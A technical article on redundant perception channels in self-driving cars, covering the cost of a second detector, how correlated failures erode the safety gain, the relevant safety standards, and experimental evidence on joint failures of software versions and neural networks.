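Retail prices give a rough idea of what another processor costs. NVIDIA sells two robot versions of its Thor processor, for $1,999 and $2,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. The car version may be priced differently, and a carmaker would also pay for the board, cooling, wiring and installation.

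### Maintaining two programs

A second channel also adds a program that must be maintained for as long as the cars are in use. Shojaei and colleagues put the life of a passenger car at 9 to 23 years, and say that meeting the industry's functional-safety standard can take years.

A classical detector is easier to maintain than a second network when the company changes its lidar. Engineers can recalculate the detectability model from the new beam angles and mounting height, while a learned detector may need new recordings and labels.

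A change to either the main network or the checker can alter how often they disagree, so engineers have to test them together again after each update. Suppose a company updates its main network 12 times a year and its classical checker twice. It would need 14 rounds of testing a year, or 42 if its cars have three different sensor layouts. Replacing the classical checker with a second network that needed monthly updates would raise the 42 rounds to 72. If the main network and the checker run on different makes of chip, the company also has to maintain two sets of programming tools.

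The engineering cost per car depends on the size of the fleet. Ten engineers at $200,000 each cost $2 million a year. Spread over a million cars, that is $2 per car a year, far less than the price of a lidar. Spread over 105 robotaxis, the size of Zoox's fleet at its smoke recall, it is about $19,000 per car a year. A large carmaker therefore has more reason to save on hardware, while a small robotaxi company has more reason to save on engineering.

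### Choosing a checker

A classical lidar detector is worth adding to a car that already has a lidar and a spare processor core. It reduces city range by about half a kilometre and can find solid obstacles that the main network missed. Using the same 5 watts to run a slightly larger main network would add very little, because that network already uses hundreds of watts. If the company also has to buy the lidar, the choice is harder, because the money might instead pay for better cameras or radar.

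The edge test needs only a camera and a radar, but the cart's system acts only within 25 metres. A car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² could stop within that distance from about 53 km/h, allowing 0.2 seconds for the radar updates and half a second for the other delays. The test might therefore help in towns, but it would be too late on a motorway. It also accepts so many empty regions that a car should not brake hard on its result alone.

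A checker that examines only objects the main network has already reported adds almost no computing, but it is too weak to be useful because it cannot find objects the network missed. Similarly, a detector of solid obstacles cannot correct a misread traffic light, however little computing it uses.

The case for a second driving system is stronger in a driverless car, because nobody on board can take over if the main computer fails. A simple checker could stop the car in its lane, but on a motorway the car also needs to pull over, which requires lane detection and a planner. An extra 350 watts over a 16-hour working day uses 5.6 kWh, which costs $1.12 at 20 cents per kWh. For a robotaxi company, the larger costs are the second computer, the engineers who maintain its software and the fares lost while the car charges.

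## How much safety two imperfect detectors add

If a car's camera channel and its radar-lidar channel each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). Weast (2020) made this argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. For comparison, Weast estimates that human drivers have one injury crash in about 50,000 hours.

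The argument matters most for testing. By the same calculation used for Waymo's recordings, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than p per hour takes about 3/p hours without a failure. Engineers would need 300 million hours to show a rate of no more than once in 100 million hours, but only 30,000 to show that one channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that in 300 hours each, and both channels could be tested on the same drives.

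Mobileye uses the same multiplication, describing the chance of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' individual chances of missing it. It therefore claims that separate channels need less test data. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) puts the requirement at tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

The company's researchers had worked out a more careful version in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatal accident in a billion hours, a thousand times better than the human rate they cite. A direct test would take more than a billion hours, roughly what 3.3 million American cars drive in a year. Their alternative doesn't need perfect independence. They call two channels' failures "one side c-approximate independent" if:

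P(both fail) ≤ c × P(channel 1 fails) × P(channel 2 fails)

If c is 1, joint failures are no more common than independence would predict, and if c is 10, they are at most ten times as common. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to three subsystems that decide by majority. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a dangerous miss and at most p of a dangerous ghost, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 6cp². The factor of 6 comes from the three pairs of subsystems that could fail together and the two kinds of error. If c is 1, each subsystem can fail as often as about once in 77,000 hours, which is why they say that about 100,000 hours of data are enough.

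This plan can tolerate some dependence. Because p is squared, if c were 100, each subsystem would have to be ten times better, and the data needed would also grow tenfold. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no measured value for c. They argue from physics that radar and cameras have opposite weaknesses. In fog, which impairs both cameras and lidar, they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts from droplets, and they count misses and ghosts separately. The radar argument is reasonable, but the lidar argument is weaker, because in fog both sensors can also miss the same distant car.

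### Why the unit of time matters

Weast multiplies two hourly failure rates, but the result depends on the unit of time. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours fails once in 36 million seconds. Multiplying two such rates per second and converting back to hours gives one joint failure in 360 billion hours, which makes the same car appear 3,600 times safer than the hourly calculation does.

The correct calculation uses the length of each failure. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the rates at which failures begin in each channel, and d₁ and d₂ their average durations. Two failures overlap if the second channel fails while the first is still failing, or the other way round. For independent failures that are short compared with the time between them:

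joint rate = λ₁λ₂d₁ + λ₁λ₂d₂ = λ₁λ₂(d₁ + d₂)

If each failure lasts one second, both channels fail together once in 180 billion hours. If each lasts half an hour, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which matches Weast's figure. His figure is therefore conservative for brief, unrelated misses and about right for long failures such as mud on a lens. But weather causes many of the long failures, and the assumption that the channels fail independently is least plausible for those.

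Engineers can avoid the problem by counting failures per obstacle instead of per hour. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this practice for systems that act only in an emergency. For example, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. For a car, each obstacle in its path would be a demand. Most published targets for cars are per hour, however, so the examples below also use hours and count a joint failure whenever both channels fail in the same hour.

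### What a small correlation does

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive the joint failure rate from the failure correlation, ρ. Give each channel a variable that is 1 in an hour when it fails and 0 otherwise. If both channels fail with probability p, each variable has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Their covariance is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds the independent one:

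covariance = p_system − p²

Here p_system is the probability that both fail. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

ρ = (p_system − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging this, and treating 1 − p as 1 because p is very small, gives:

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is 1 in 100 million, so the correlation accounts for almost all of the joint failures. The total is 101 times the figure for independent detectors, so Mobileye's c would have to be about 101.

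| Failure correlation ρ | Average time between joint failures | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 50 million hours | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 million hours | 11 |
| 0.01 | 990,000 hours | 101 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 hours | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 hours | 10,000 |

Even at a correlation of 0.01, the second channel works in about 99 per cent of the cases where the first fails. This is a large gain in safety, although only a hundredth of the gain Weast calculated. Weast's goal was 10 million hours between failures, which these channels would reach only if the correlation were below about 0.0009.

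Adding the second channel reduces failures by a factor of p/p_system = 1/(ρ + p), which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ stays at 0.01, the reduction is at most a hundredfold, however good both channels become.

This is a problem for Mobileye's bound because c is about 1 + ρ/p, so c grows if ρ stays the same while engineers make the subsystems fail less often. With ρ fixed at 0.01, meeting Mobileye's target would require each subsystem to fail no more than once in about 60 million hours, compared with once in 77,000 hours if c were 1. The mathematics doesn't determine whether such improvements would leave c, ρ or neither unchanged, because that depends on which failures the engineers remove.

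A low correlation can also be misleading when one channel is much better than the other. For unequal channels, the exact formula is:

p_system = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For a checker, the failure rate during hours when the main network fails is a more useful number than ρ, the correlation between their failures. Suppose the main network fails in 1 hour in 10,000 and a simple checker fails in 1 hour in 100. If the checker fails every time the network does, it is useless, yet ρ is only about 0.1. With two equally good channels, the same ρ would still allow a tenfold improvement.

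### How much test data correlation costs

Gottschalk and colleagues also estimated how many labelled images engineers would need to prove that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. They started from the 2019 death rate in German traffic, about one per 250 million kilometres. They assumed people will expect automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors may cause only a tenth to a half of the remaining deaths. They also assumed one labelled image for every 1 to 10 metres of driving, and confidence levels from 95 to 99.99 per cent.

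| What engineers test | Images needed, best case | Images needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Two channels with ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million | 2 billion |
| Three channels with correlations of 0.01 | 5 billion | 94 trillion |

In the best case, testing two independent channels separately takes about 29,000 times less data than testing the whole system, but a correlation of 0.01 between the channels cuts that saving to about 40 times. At the researchers' lowest labelling cost of €0.775 per image, this correlation raises the cost of testing the two channels from about €40 million to €29 billion. Testing the whole system would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

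The estimates are rough, as the wide ranges show, and the figures for independent channels depend on the choice of unit. Gottschalk and colleagues multiply failure probabilities per kilometre. If they had used probabilities per 10-metre image, the 52 million would have fallen to about 5 million. The figure for correlated channels would not have changed, provided ρ stayed the same. The choice of unit therefore changes the estimated benefit of independence, but not the main conclusion that even a weak correlation removes most of the saving.

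These figures assume that engineers already know ρ. Gottschalk and colleagues show that finding it out takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose the true correlation is exactly zero. In N hours of driving, the measured correlation will still differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√N. To get the full benefit of redundancy, engineers have to show that ρ is no larger than p, so they need:

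z/√N ≤ p, or N ≥ z²/p²

For a one-sided test at 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.645. With p = 0.0001, N is about 270 million hours. Testing both channels together as one system takes 300 million hours.

The statistical approximation behind this result is poor for such rare events, since even 270 million hours would contain only about three joint failures. But simple counting gives a similar figure. To show that channel 2 fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 of the hours when channel 1 fails, engineers need about 30,000 failures of channel 1 in which channel 2 worked. Channel 1 fails once in 10,000 hours, so collecting them takes 300 million hours. If engineers would accept a joint failure rate of 1 in a million hours, they need only 300 such failures, which takes 3 million hours, but testing that rate directly takes just as long.

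The solution is to find failures more cheaply than by driving test cars. A million customers' cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would provide 300 million hours of driving annually. But when both channels miss an obstacle, neither records it, so a person or another system has to establish what was on the road. Staged tests and simulations can produce failures faster, but these are useful only if they resemble the failures that happen in traffic.

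### Why channels built separately still fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations far above 0.01 in their own experiments with small image-recognition networks. Two channels can be correlated even if their designers work separately. Eckhardt and Lee showed this for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They studied software for uses such as flight control, where several teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. Engineers often assumed that such programs would fail independently because the teams worked independently.

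Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that such teams might write. For each input x, they let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Later researchers call this the difficulty of the input. If two teams' programs are drawn at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the teams do not influence each other. But the average over all inputs is:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

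Here p, the average of θ, is the failure probability of a typical program. If some inputs are more difficult than others, the variance of θ is positive, and even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands on tails with a probability of 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone chooses the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands on tails half the time. Because the same condition affects both coins, both land on tails with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.26, instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

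The effect is much larger for rare failures. Suppose 1 per cent of driving hours are hard for both channels, perhaps because of fog or heavy rain at night. In a hard hour each channel fails with a probability of 0.01, and in any other hour with a probability of 0.00001:

p = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.00011

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.01² + 0.99 × 0.00001² = 0.000001

If the two channels failed independently across all hours, they would fail together about 12 times in a billion hours. But they fail together about 1,000 times, or 83 times as often, although the correlation between their failures is only 0.009. Hard hours account for 91 per cent of each channel's failures and nearly all of the joint ones, even though each channel works 99 per cent of the time in those hours and the two fail independently within them.

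A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs. They chose these numbers as an illustration because they had no data on how difficulty varies in practice.

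The theorem also describes the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair can do better, and might even never fail together. A carmaker installs only one pair of detectors, which could be better than average. But to claim this, the carmaker would need evidence about that pair, which leads back to the problem of test data.

Improving the detectors can also increase their dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. In the driving example, suppose both teams remove nine tenths of the failures in ordinary hours. Each channel fails less often, but the number of joint failures hardly changes, because nearly all of them happen in hard hours. The car is slightly safer, but multiplying the channels' failure rates now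 underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of about 98, up from 83.

### Channels with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If teams use different methods, an input can be difficult for one and easy for the other. Each channel then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and:

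P(both fail) = average of θ_A × θ_B = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the situations that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, and the channels then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose each channel still has 1 per cent of hours that are hard for it, but never the same hours as the other. Whenever one channel's failure probability is 0.01, the other's is 0.00001. The joint rate falls to about 2 in a billion hours, a sixth of the independent figure. The outcome depends on how far the hard hours overlap:

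| Share of each channel's hard hours that are also hard for the other | Joint failures per billion hours | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.17 times |
| 1% | 12 | The same |
| 10% | 102 | 8 times |
| 50% | 501 | 41 times |
| All | 1,000 | 83 times |

Each channel has the same failure rate in every row, so testing the channels separately could not show which row describes the car. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1 per cent.

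The best theoretical argument for pairing a camera network with classical radar processing is that they tend to have trouble in different conditions. A low sun makes detection harder for the camera but not for the radar, while guardrails along a road mainly affect the radar. But the two still share some weaknesses, such as detecting a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Joint failures concentrate in these shared weaknesses, so a few such situations can cancel the benefit of all the differences elsewhere.

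Judging by the table, avoiding conditions that are hard for both channels would also reduce joint failures, without a better detector. If the overlap is 10 per cent, these conditions make up only 0.1 per cent of driving hours, and a car that stayed parked during them would have about 2 joint failures in a billion hours instead of 102. Slowing down would prevent some of these failures, but as with Tesla's cameras, the car first has to recognise the conditions.

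Engineers can also measure each channel separately in hard and ordinary hours. In the example where both channels fail more often in the same hours, multiplying their failure rates within each group gives the correct joint rate for that group, because the failures are independent once the conditions are known. A few hundred hard hours would give a rough estimate of a failure rate of 1 in 100, whereas testing a joint rate of 1 in a million directly takes 3 million hours. The method works only if engineers have identified every condition that makes both channels worse. If heavy rain and worn lane markings both matter but engineers sort the hours only by rain, the failures within each group remain partly dependent. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images by how uncertain their networks were, and the failures within each group were still correlated.

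Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, divide up driving in a similar way to estimate how often perception errors lead to collisions. They multiply the error rate by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a crash. They treat the two as independent but let both vary with road type and speed range, which removes the dependence those factors cause. A sudden downpour in dense traffic could still make errors more likely just when they are most dangerous.

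### What the safety standards require

Car companies have to justify a second channel under two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software bug, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, such as a camera network that fails to recognise an overturned truck.

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two parts of a system, which is called decomposition. Both parts can then meet level B, one can meet C and the other A, or one can meet D while the other has no safety grade. The last option suits the simplex design, where the simple checker is the part that engineers must prove safe.

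Each part must be able to satisfy the original safety requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. To show independence, engineers analyse two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part causes the other to fail, for example when a crashed network fills the memory that the checker needs. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply or clock. Engineers must show that no plausible cause of either kind remains, or that some other measure controls it. Two copies of the same program are generally not independent enough. Integration of the two parts must still meet level D.

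The standard requires a reasoned analysis, but not a measured value of ρ. This is sensible for power supplies and memory, since an engineer can trace the wiring and list what is shared. It is much less effective for perception, because two detectors with separate sensors, computers and code can pass the analysis and still both make more errors during the same foggy hours.

ISO 21448 covers fog and is more explicit about test data. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the test driving that this standard calls for. An annex to the standard lets engineers set an easier target for each channel only if either channel can keep the car safe alone and the two have no shared way of failing, including a shared weakness in what they can detect. They must analyse whether the channels are independent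 and include any remaining dependence in the statistics.

The review describes two statistical models of sensor failure. The binomial model assumes that sensors fail independently. The beta-binomial model lets the failure probability vary from one occasion to the next, as Eckhardt and Lee did. For two equally good channels, it gives the same formula as Gottschalk and colleagues', with ρ measuring how much the probability varies. Engineers can use the model to calculate the effect of a given ρ, but they have to supply its value themselves.

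Betschinske and colleagues rate the mathematics of redundancy as clear and ready to use, but they see a moderate threat to validity if engineers overlook a dependence between the channels. Engineers also need full knowledge of the system's internal design, so an outside tester could not apply the method to a finished car. Combining the results also lowers confidence. If engineers test each channel at 95 per cent confidence, they can guarantee only 90 per cent confidence for the pair.

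The review concludes that the method will mostly suit parts of a function, and that a fully independent second channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is typically "neither economically feasible nor desirable". Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the research, and its customers are sensitive to the price of each sensor. A robotaxi company can afford more hardware per car, and Mobileye has built two complete channels. But none of the ten approaches in the review, including redundancy, could fully replace test driving on real roads.

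## Evidence on whether different detectors fail together

To measure how often two detectors fail together, engineers need recordings for which someone has established which obstacles were really there. They run both detectors on the recordings and count how many obstacles both find, how many only one finds and how many neither finds. In this invented example, a camera network and a radar detector process the same 10,000 objects:

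| | Radar finds | Radar misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera finds** | 9,360 | 440 | 9,800 |
| **Camera misses** | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Total** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The camera misses 2 per cent of the objects and the radar 5 per cent. If the failures were independent, both would miss 0.02 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 10 objects. They actually miss 60, six times as many. The formula for unequal channels gives the failure correlation:

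ρ = (0.006 − 0.001) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.16

The middle row is the most useful for an engineer deciding whether to add the radar. The radar finds 95 per cent of all objects, but only 70 per cent (140 of 200) of those the camera misses. Adding it therefore reduces the misses by a factor of 3.3, rather than the factor of 20 expected if the two sensors missed objects independently.

A few hundred camera misses are enough for this estimate. With 200, the 70 per cent figure is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, provided each miss involves a different obstacle rather than the same one in successive frames. Strong dependence can be detected with this little data, and the enormous tests described in the previous section are needed only to prove that two detectors are almost independent.

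The overall figure doesn't reveal why the failures go together. Suppose the same 10,000 objects divide by distance like this:

| Distance | Objects | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 m | 9,000 | 40 | 130 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Over 50 m | 1,000 | 160 | 370 | 59 | 59 |

Within each group, the detectors fail together no more often than independence predicts. The sixfold excess overall arises because distant objects are hard for both to detect. This matters little for a car in town, which needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, because the detectors jointly missed only 1 of the 9,000 nearer objects. The 60 joint misses would be much more worrying if they were pedestrians at 15 metres in the rain.

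Engineers also need to split the results by weather and occlusion (one object hiding another). No detector on the car can find a pedestrian who is completely hidden behind a van, but she still counts as a joint miss. If an excess of joint misses remains after all these splits, the detectors share a weakness that the engineers have not listed.

Labels that mark nothing real also inflate the count of joint misses. If 20 of the 10,000 labels are wrong in this way, both detectors "miss" all 20, and these make up a third of the joint misses. Removing them lowers ρ from 0.16 to 0.11. If both detectors miss a real obstacle that nobody labelled, that joint miss is not counted.

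### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on joint failure dates from 1986 and involved ordinary programs, not detectors. Knight and Leveson describe it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

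They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100.

More than one program failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

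Pairs of programs varied widely in how often they failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Their ρ was about 0.59. Programs 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that independence predicts, so their ρ was nearly zero. Nothing about how the students had worked would have shown in advance which pair's failures would be nearly independent.

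Some programs failed together because the students who wrote them had made the same mistake. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

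A shared mistake did not always cause many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made the programs fail together on only eight inputs. Faults that looked unrelated could also make programs fail on the same input. Similarly, a camera network might miss a pedestrian because her clothes are dark while the radar misses her because she is walking across its field of view, so the car would not detect her.

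### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment drew years of criticism, mainly from the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, who had developed the method of writing several versions of a program. Avizienis attributed the result to a "casual programming process" by students working without strict rules. The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests too few and the task too small to allow much variety. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

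In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that researchers should count cases where programs fail on the same input, not identical faults. They found no evidence that the six-language study had tested for such cases. They add that the study's 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms, so the six programs had less room to differ than the 27 in their own experiment.

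The reply is partisan and quotes criticisms selectively, but one of its arguments is hard to dismiss. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that they did not fail independently. The team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why hardware is different. Hardware parts that wear out tend to fail at unrelated times, so duplicating them is very effective. Design faults are present from the start, and there is no similar reason to expect two programs' faults to be unrelated.

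The dispute left open how much stricter development would reduce joint failures, and it obscured how well redundancy had worked. According to the figures in the reply, an average program in the 1986 experiment failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while an average group of three deciding by majority failed on 4 in 100,000, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 1 input in a million. Knight and Leveson wrote that several versions might still achieve the reliability an engineer needs, but they objected to calculating that reliability as if the versions failed independently.

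Aircraft and nuclear engineers face the same problem at much lower failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability such systems need. They also consider the informal arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

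People wrote all 27 programs in the same language, and every program received the same input. A camera network and a classical radar detector differ far more than that, so the experiment shows that separately written programs can fail together but doesn't estimate how often a car's detectors would. The experiment may become more relevant to the classical detector's code because language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. If one model writes both versions, they could easily contain the same misunderstanding.

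### Networks that misread the same images

Neural networks learn their rules from examples, so two networks could in principle make quite different mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same structure and the same kind of random starting values, and repeated each combination ten times.

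The correlation ρ was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and about 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Adding a layer to one of the networks or changing the starting values barely changed the result. Training a second, differently shaped network on the same data is therefore likely to produce a checker with little independence from the first network.

Separate training data lowered the correlation but may not have made the pair safer, because it also made each network slightly worse. The average error rate was 10.4 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent without it. By the formula from the previous section, both networks misread the same letter about 6.5 per cent of the time, with or without separate training data. For small colour photographs of animals and machines, ρ fell from 0.73 to 0.66, but the calculated joint failure rate rose from 22 to 26 per cent.

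The researchers also trained two networks together, with a penalty whenever one repeated the other's mistake. A mild penalty lowered ρ to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty pushed ρ below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. Low correlation is a poor target by itself because it is easy to achieve with inaccurate detectors.

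Giving the networks different inputs had a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues showed each of five networks a flat view of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average ρ was about 0.25. Each network alone was right on about 70 to 82 per cent of the digits. All five were wrong on about 3 per cent, compared with the roughly 0.1 per cent expected if they had failed independently.

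These are toy images, and the networks had to name a character rather than find an obstacle. Their error rates of 10 to 30 per cent are far higher than any car could tolerate, and ρ may differ when failures are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the findings do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. But different views reduced the correlation more than different network structures did, which is consistent with the case for a second sensor.

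### Camera and lidar networks on real roads

Cao and colleagues analysed recordings that are much closer to driving conditions. They were looking for disagreements between a camera network and a lidar network, but we can also use the counts given earlier to calculate how strongly the two networks' failures are correlated.

| Distance | Both miss, if independent | Both miss | ρ | Share of camera misses that the lidar network finds |
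|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 3% | 5% | 0.16 | 72% |
| 10 to 30 m | 13% | 20% | 0.29 | 54% |
| 30 to 50 m | 27% | 35% | 0.36 | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 48% | 58% | 0.51 | 24% |
| All distances | 21% | 31% | 0.40 | 42% |

The camera and lidar networks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This is true at every distance, and the correlation grows with range, so the lidar network is least useful as a check at long range, where the camera network most needs one. Within 10 metres, the lidar network finds 72 per cent of the objects that the camera network misses. Beyond 50 metres, it finds only 24 per cent of these, but 83 per cent of the objects that the camera network finds.

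Distance explains only part of the dependence. Both networks missed 31 per cent of all objects. That figure would have been 21 per cent if they had failed independently, and about 24 per cent if they had failed independently within each of the four distance ranges. So roughly three quarters of the excess over 21 per cent must have other causes. Cao and colleagues found that both networks usually miss distant pedestrians who reflect few laser beams, which is probably one of these causes. Their label for such cases was right 82 per cent of the time.

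The type of object matters too. The two networks missed the same 37 per cent of pedestrians and the same 23 per cent of cars. The correlation ρ is nevertheless lower for pedestrians (0.31) than for cars and trucks (about 0.5), because each network also missed many pedestrians that the other found. A lower ρ therefore does not always mean fewer shared misses.

Better detectors can reduce joint misses. Cao and colleagues paired the same lidar network with three camera networks of increasing quality. The weakest found about 13 per cent of the pedestrians that the lidar network had missed, and the strongest found 27 per cent. Many of the joint misses therefore occurred because the weaker camera network failed to recognise pedestrians whom a camera could have detected.

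The absolute numbers are much too high for a car in service, partly because the overlap test counts some misplaced boxes as misses. An inaccurate label could also make both networks fail that test on the same object. The study has no results by weather or lighting, because the researchers looked for explanations in the properties of each object, and the recordings describe those conditions only for whole scenes.

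Both detectors in the study were neural networks. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Gottschalk and colleagues tested a camera network against a classical radar or lidar detector, so their correlations don't show how well that combination works. A classical lidar detector would receive the same few laser points from a distant pedestrian as a lidar network does, and might miss her too. But it would not depend on having learned what pedestrians look like. These two effects would change ρ in opposite directions, and only a measurement could show which is stronger.

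Engineers could make that measurement with existing recordings. Bansal and colleagues have already run their classical lidar detector on Waymo's public data, so engineers could run a camera network on the same scenes and count the obstacles that both missed. The 16 clear-weather scenes Bansal and colleagues used would be too easy, because by their count the lidar detector missed nothing. The test would need rain, darkness, low obstacles such as tyres, and a few hundred camera misses.

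### Estimating misses without labels

Labelling is expensive, and a carmaker's customers drive far more than anyone could label. A statistical alternative is to estimate each sensor's reliability from how often the sensors agree. Berk and colleagues proposed such a method in 2019, using Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible reliabilities and narrows it as data arrive. They tested it on simulated data.

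In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) then tested the method on real recordings from an area that five sensors all covered. For comparison, they used a high-resolution lidar and human labelling to establish what was really there. The estimated reliabilities were of the same order of magnitude as the true ones but did not match them exactly.

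A simpler calculation, which ecologists use to count animals, illustrates both the idea and its main difficulty. In the invented example at the start of this section, the camera and radar both found 9,360 objects, only the camera found 440 and only the radar found 140. Nobody needs labels to count these, if ghosts are ignored. If the sensors fail independently, the number of objects that both missed is:

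440 × 140 / 9,360 = 6.6

The true number was 60. The calculation fails because it assumes that the sensors miss objects independently, which is what engineers want to test. An object that every sensor misses does not appear in the data, so any such method must assume something about how the failures are related. Adding sensors helps, because a third can detect some of the objects that the first two both missed, but even five sensors can all miss the same object.

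An estimate that is off by a factor of a few is acceptable for telling whether a sensor misses 1 object in 100 or 1 in 1,000. It is a serious problem for joint failures, because an estimate nine times too low would make the car look nine times safer than it is. The method is therefore better suited to monitoring individual sensors across a fleet, for example to notice when one is getting worse, than to proving that two sensors fail independently.

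### Weather, light and dirt

Because the correlation is so hard to measure, engineers also list the causes that could make both channels fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides such a list for cameras, lidar and radar. It sorts faults by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. In a synergistic fault, several faults act at once and make each other worse.

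Most hardware faults affect only one type of sensor. Camera pixels die, lidar lasers weaken with age, and radar amplifiers lose strength. A worn laser has no effect on a camera, so the assumption of independence is most reasonable for these faults, as long as the sensors have separate power supplies.

Sensors are more likely to share faults caused by the environment. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar but hardly affects radar. Radar can also measure through a snowstorm, but it may fail when snow sticks to the car, because mud, ice or water on its cover weakens the signal. Slush can cover the radar, the camera lens and the lidar window at the same time.

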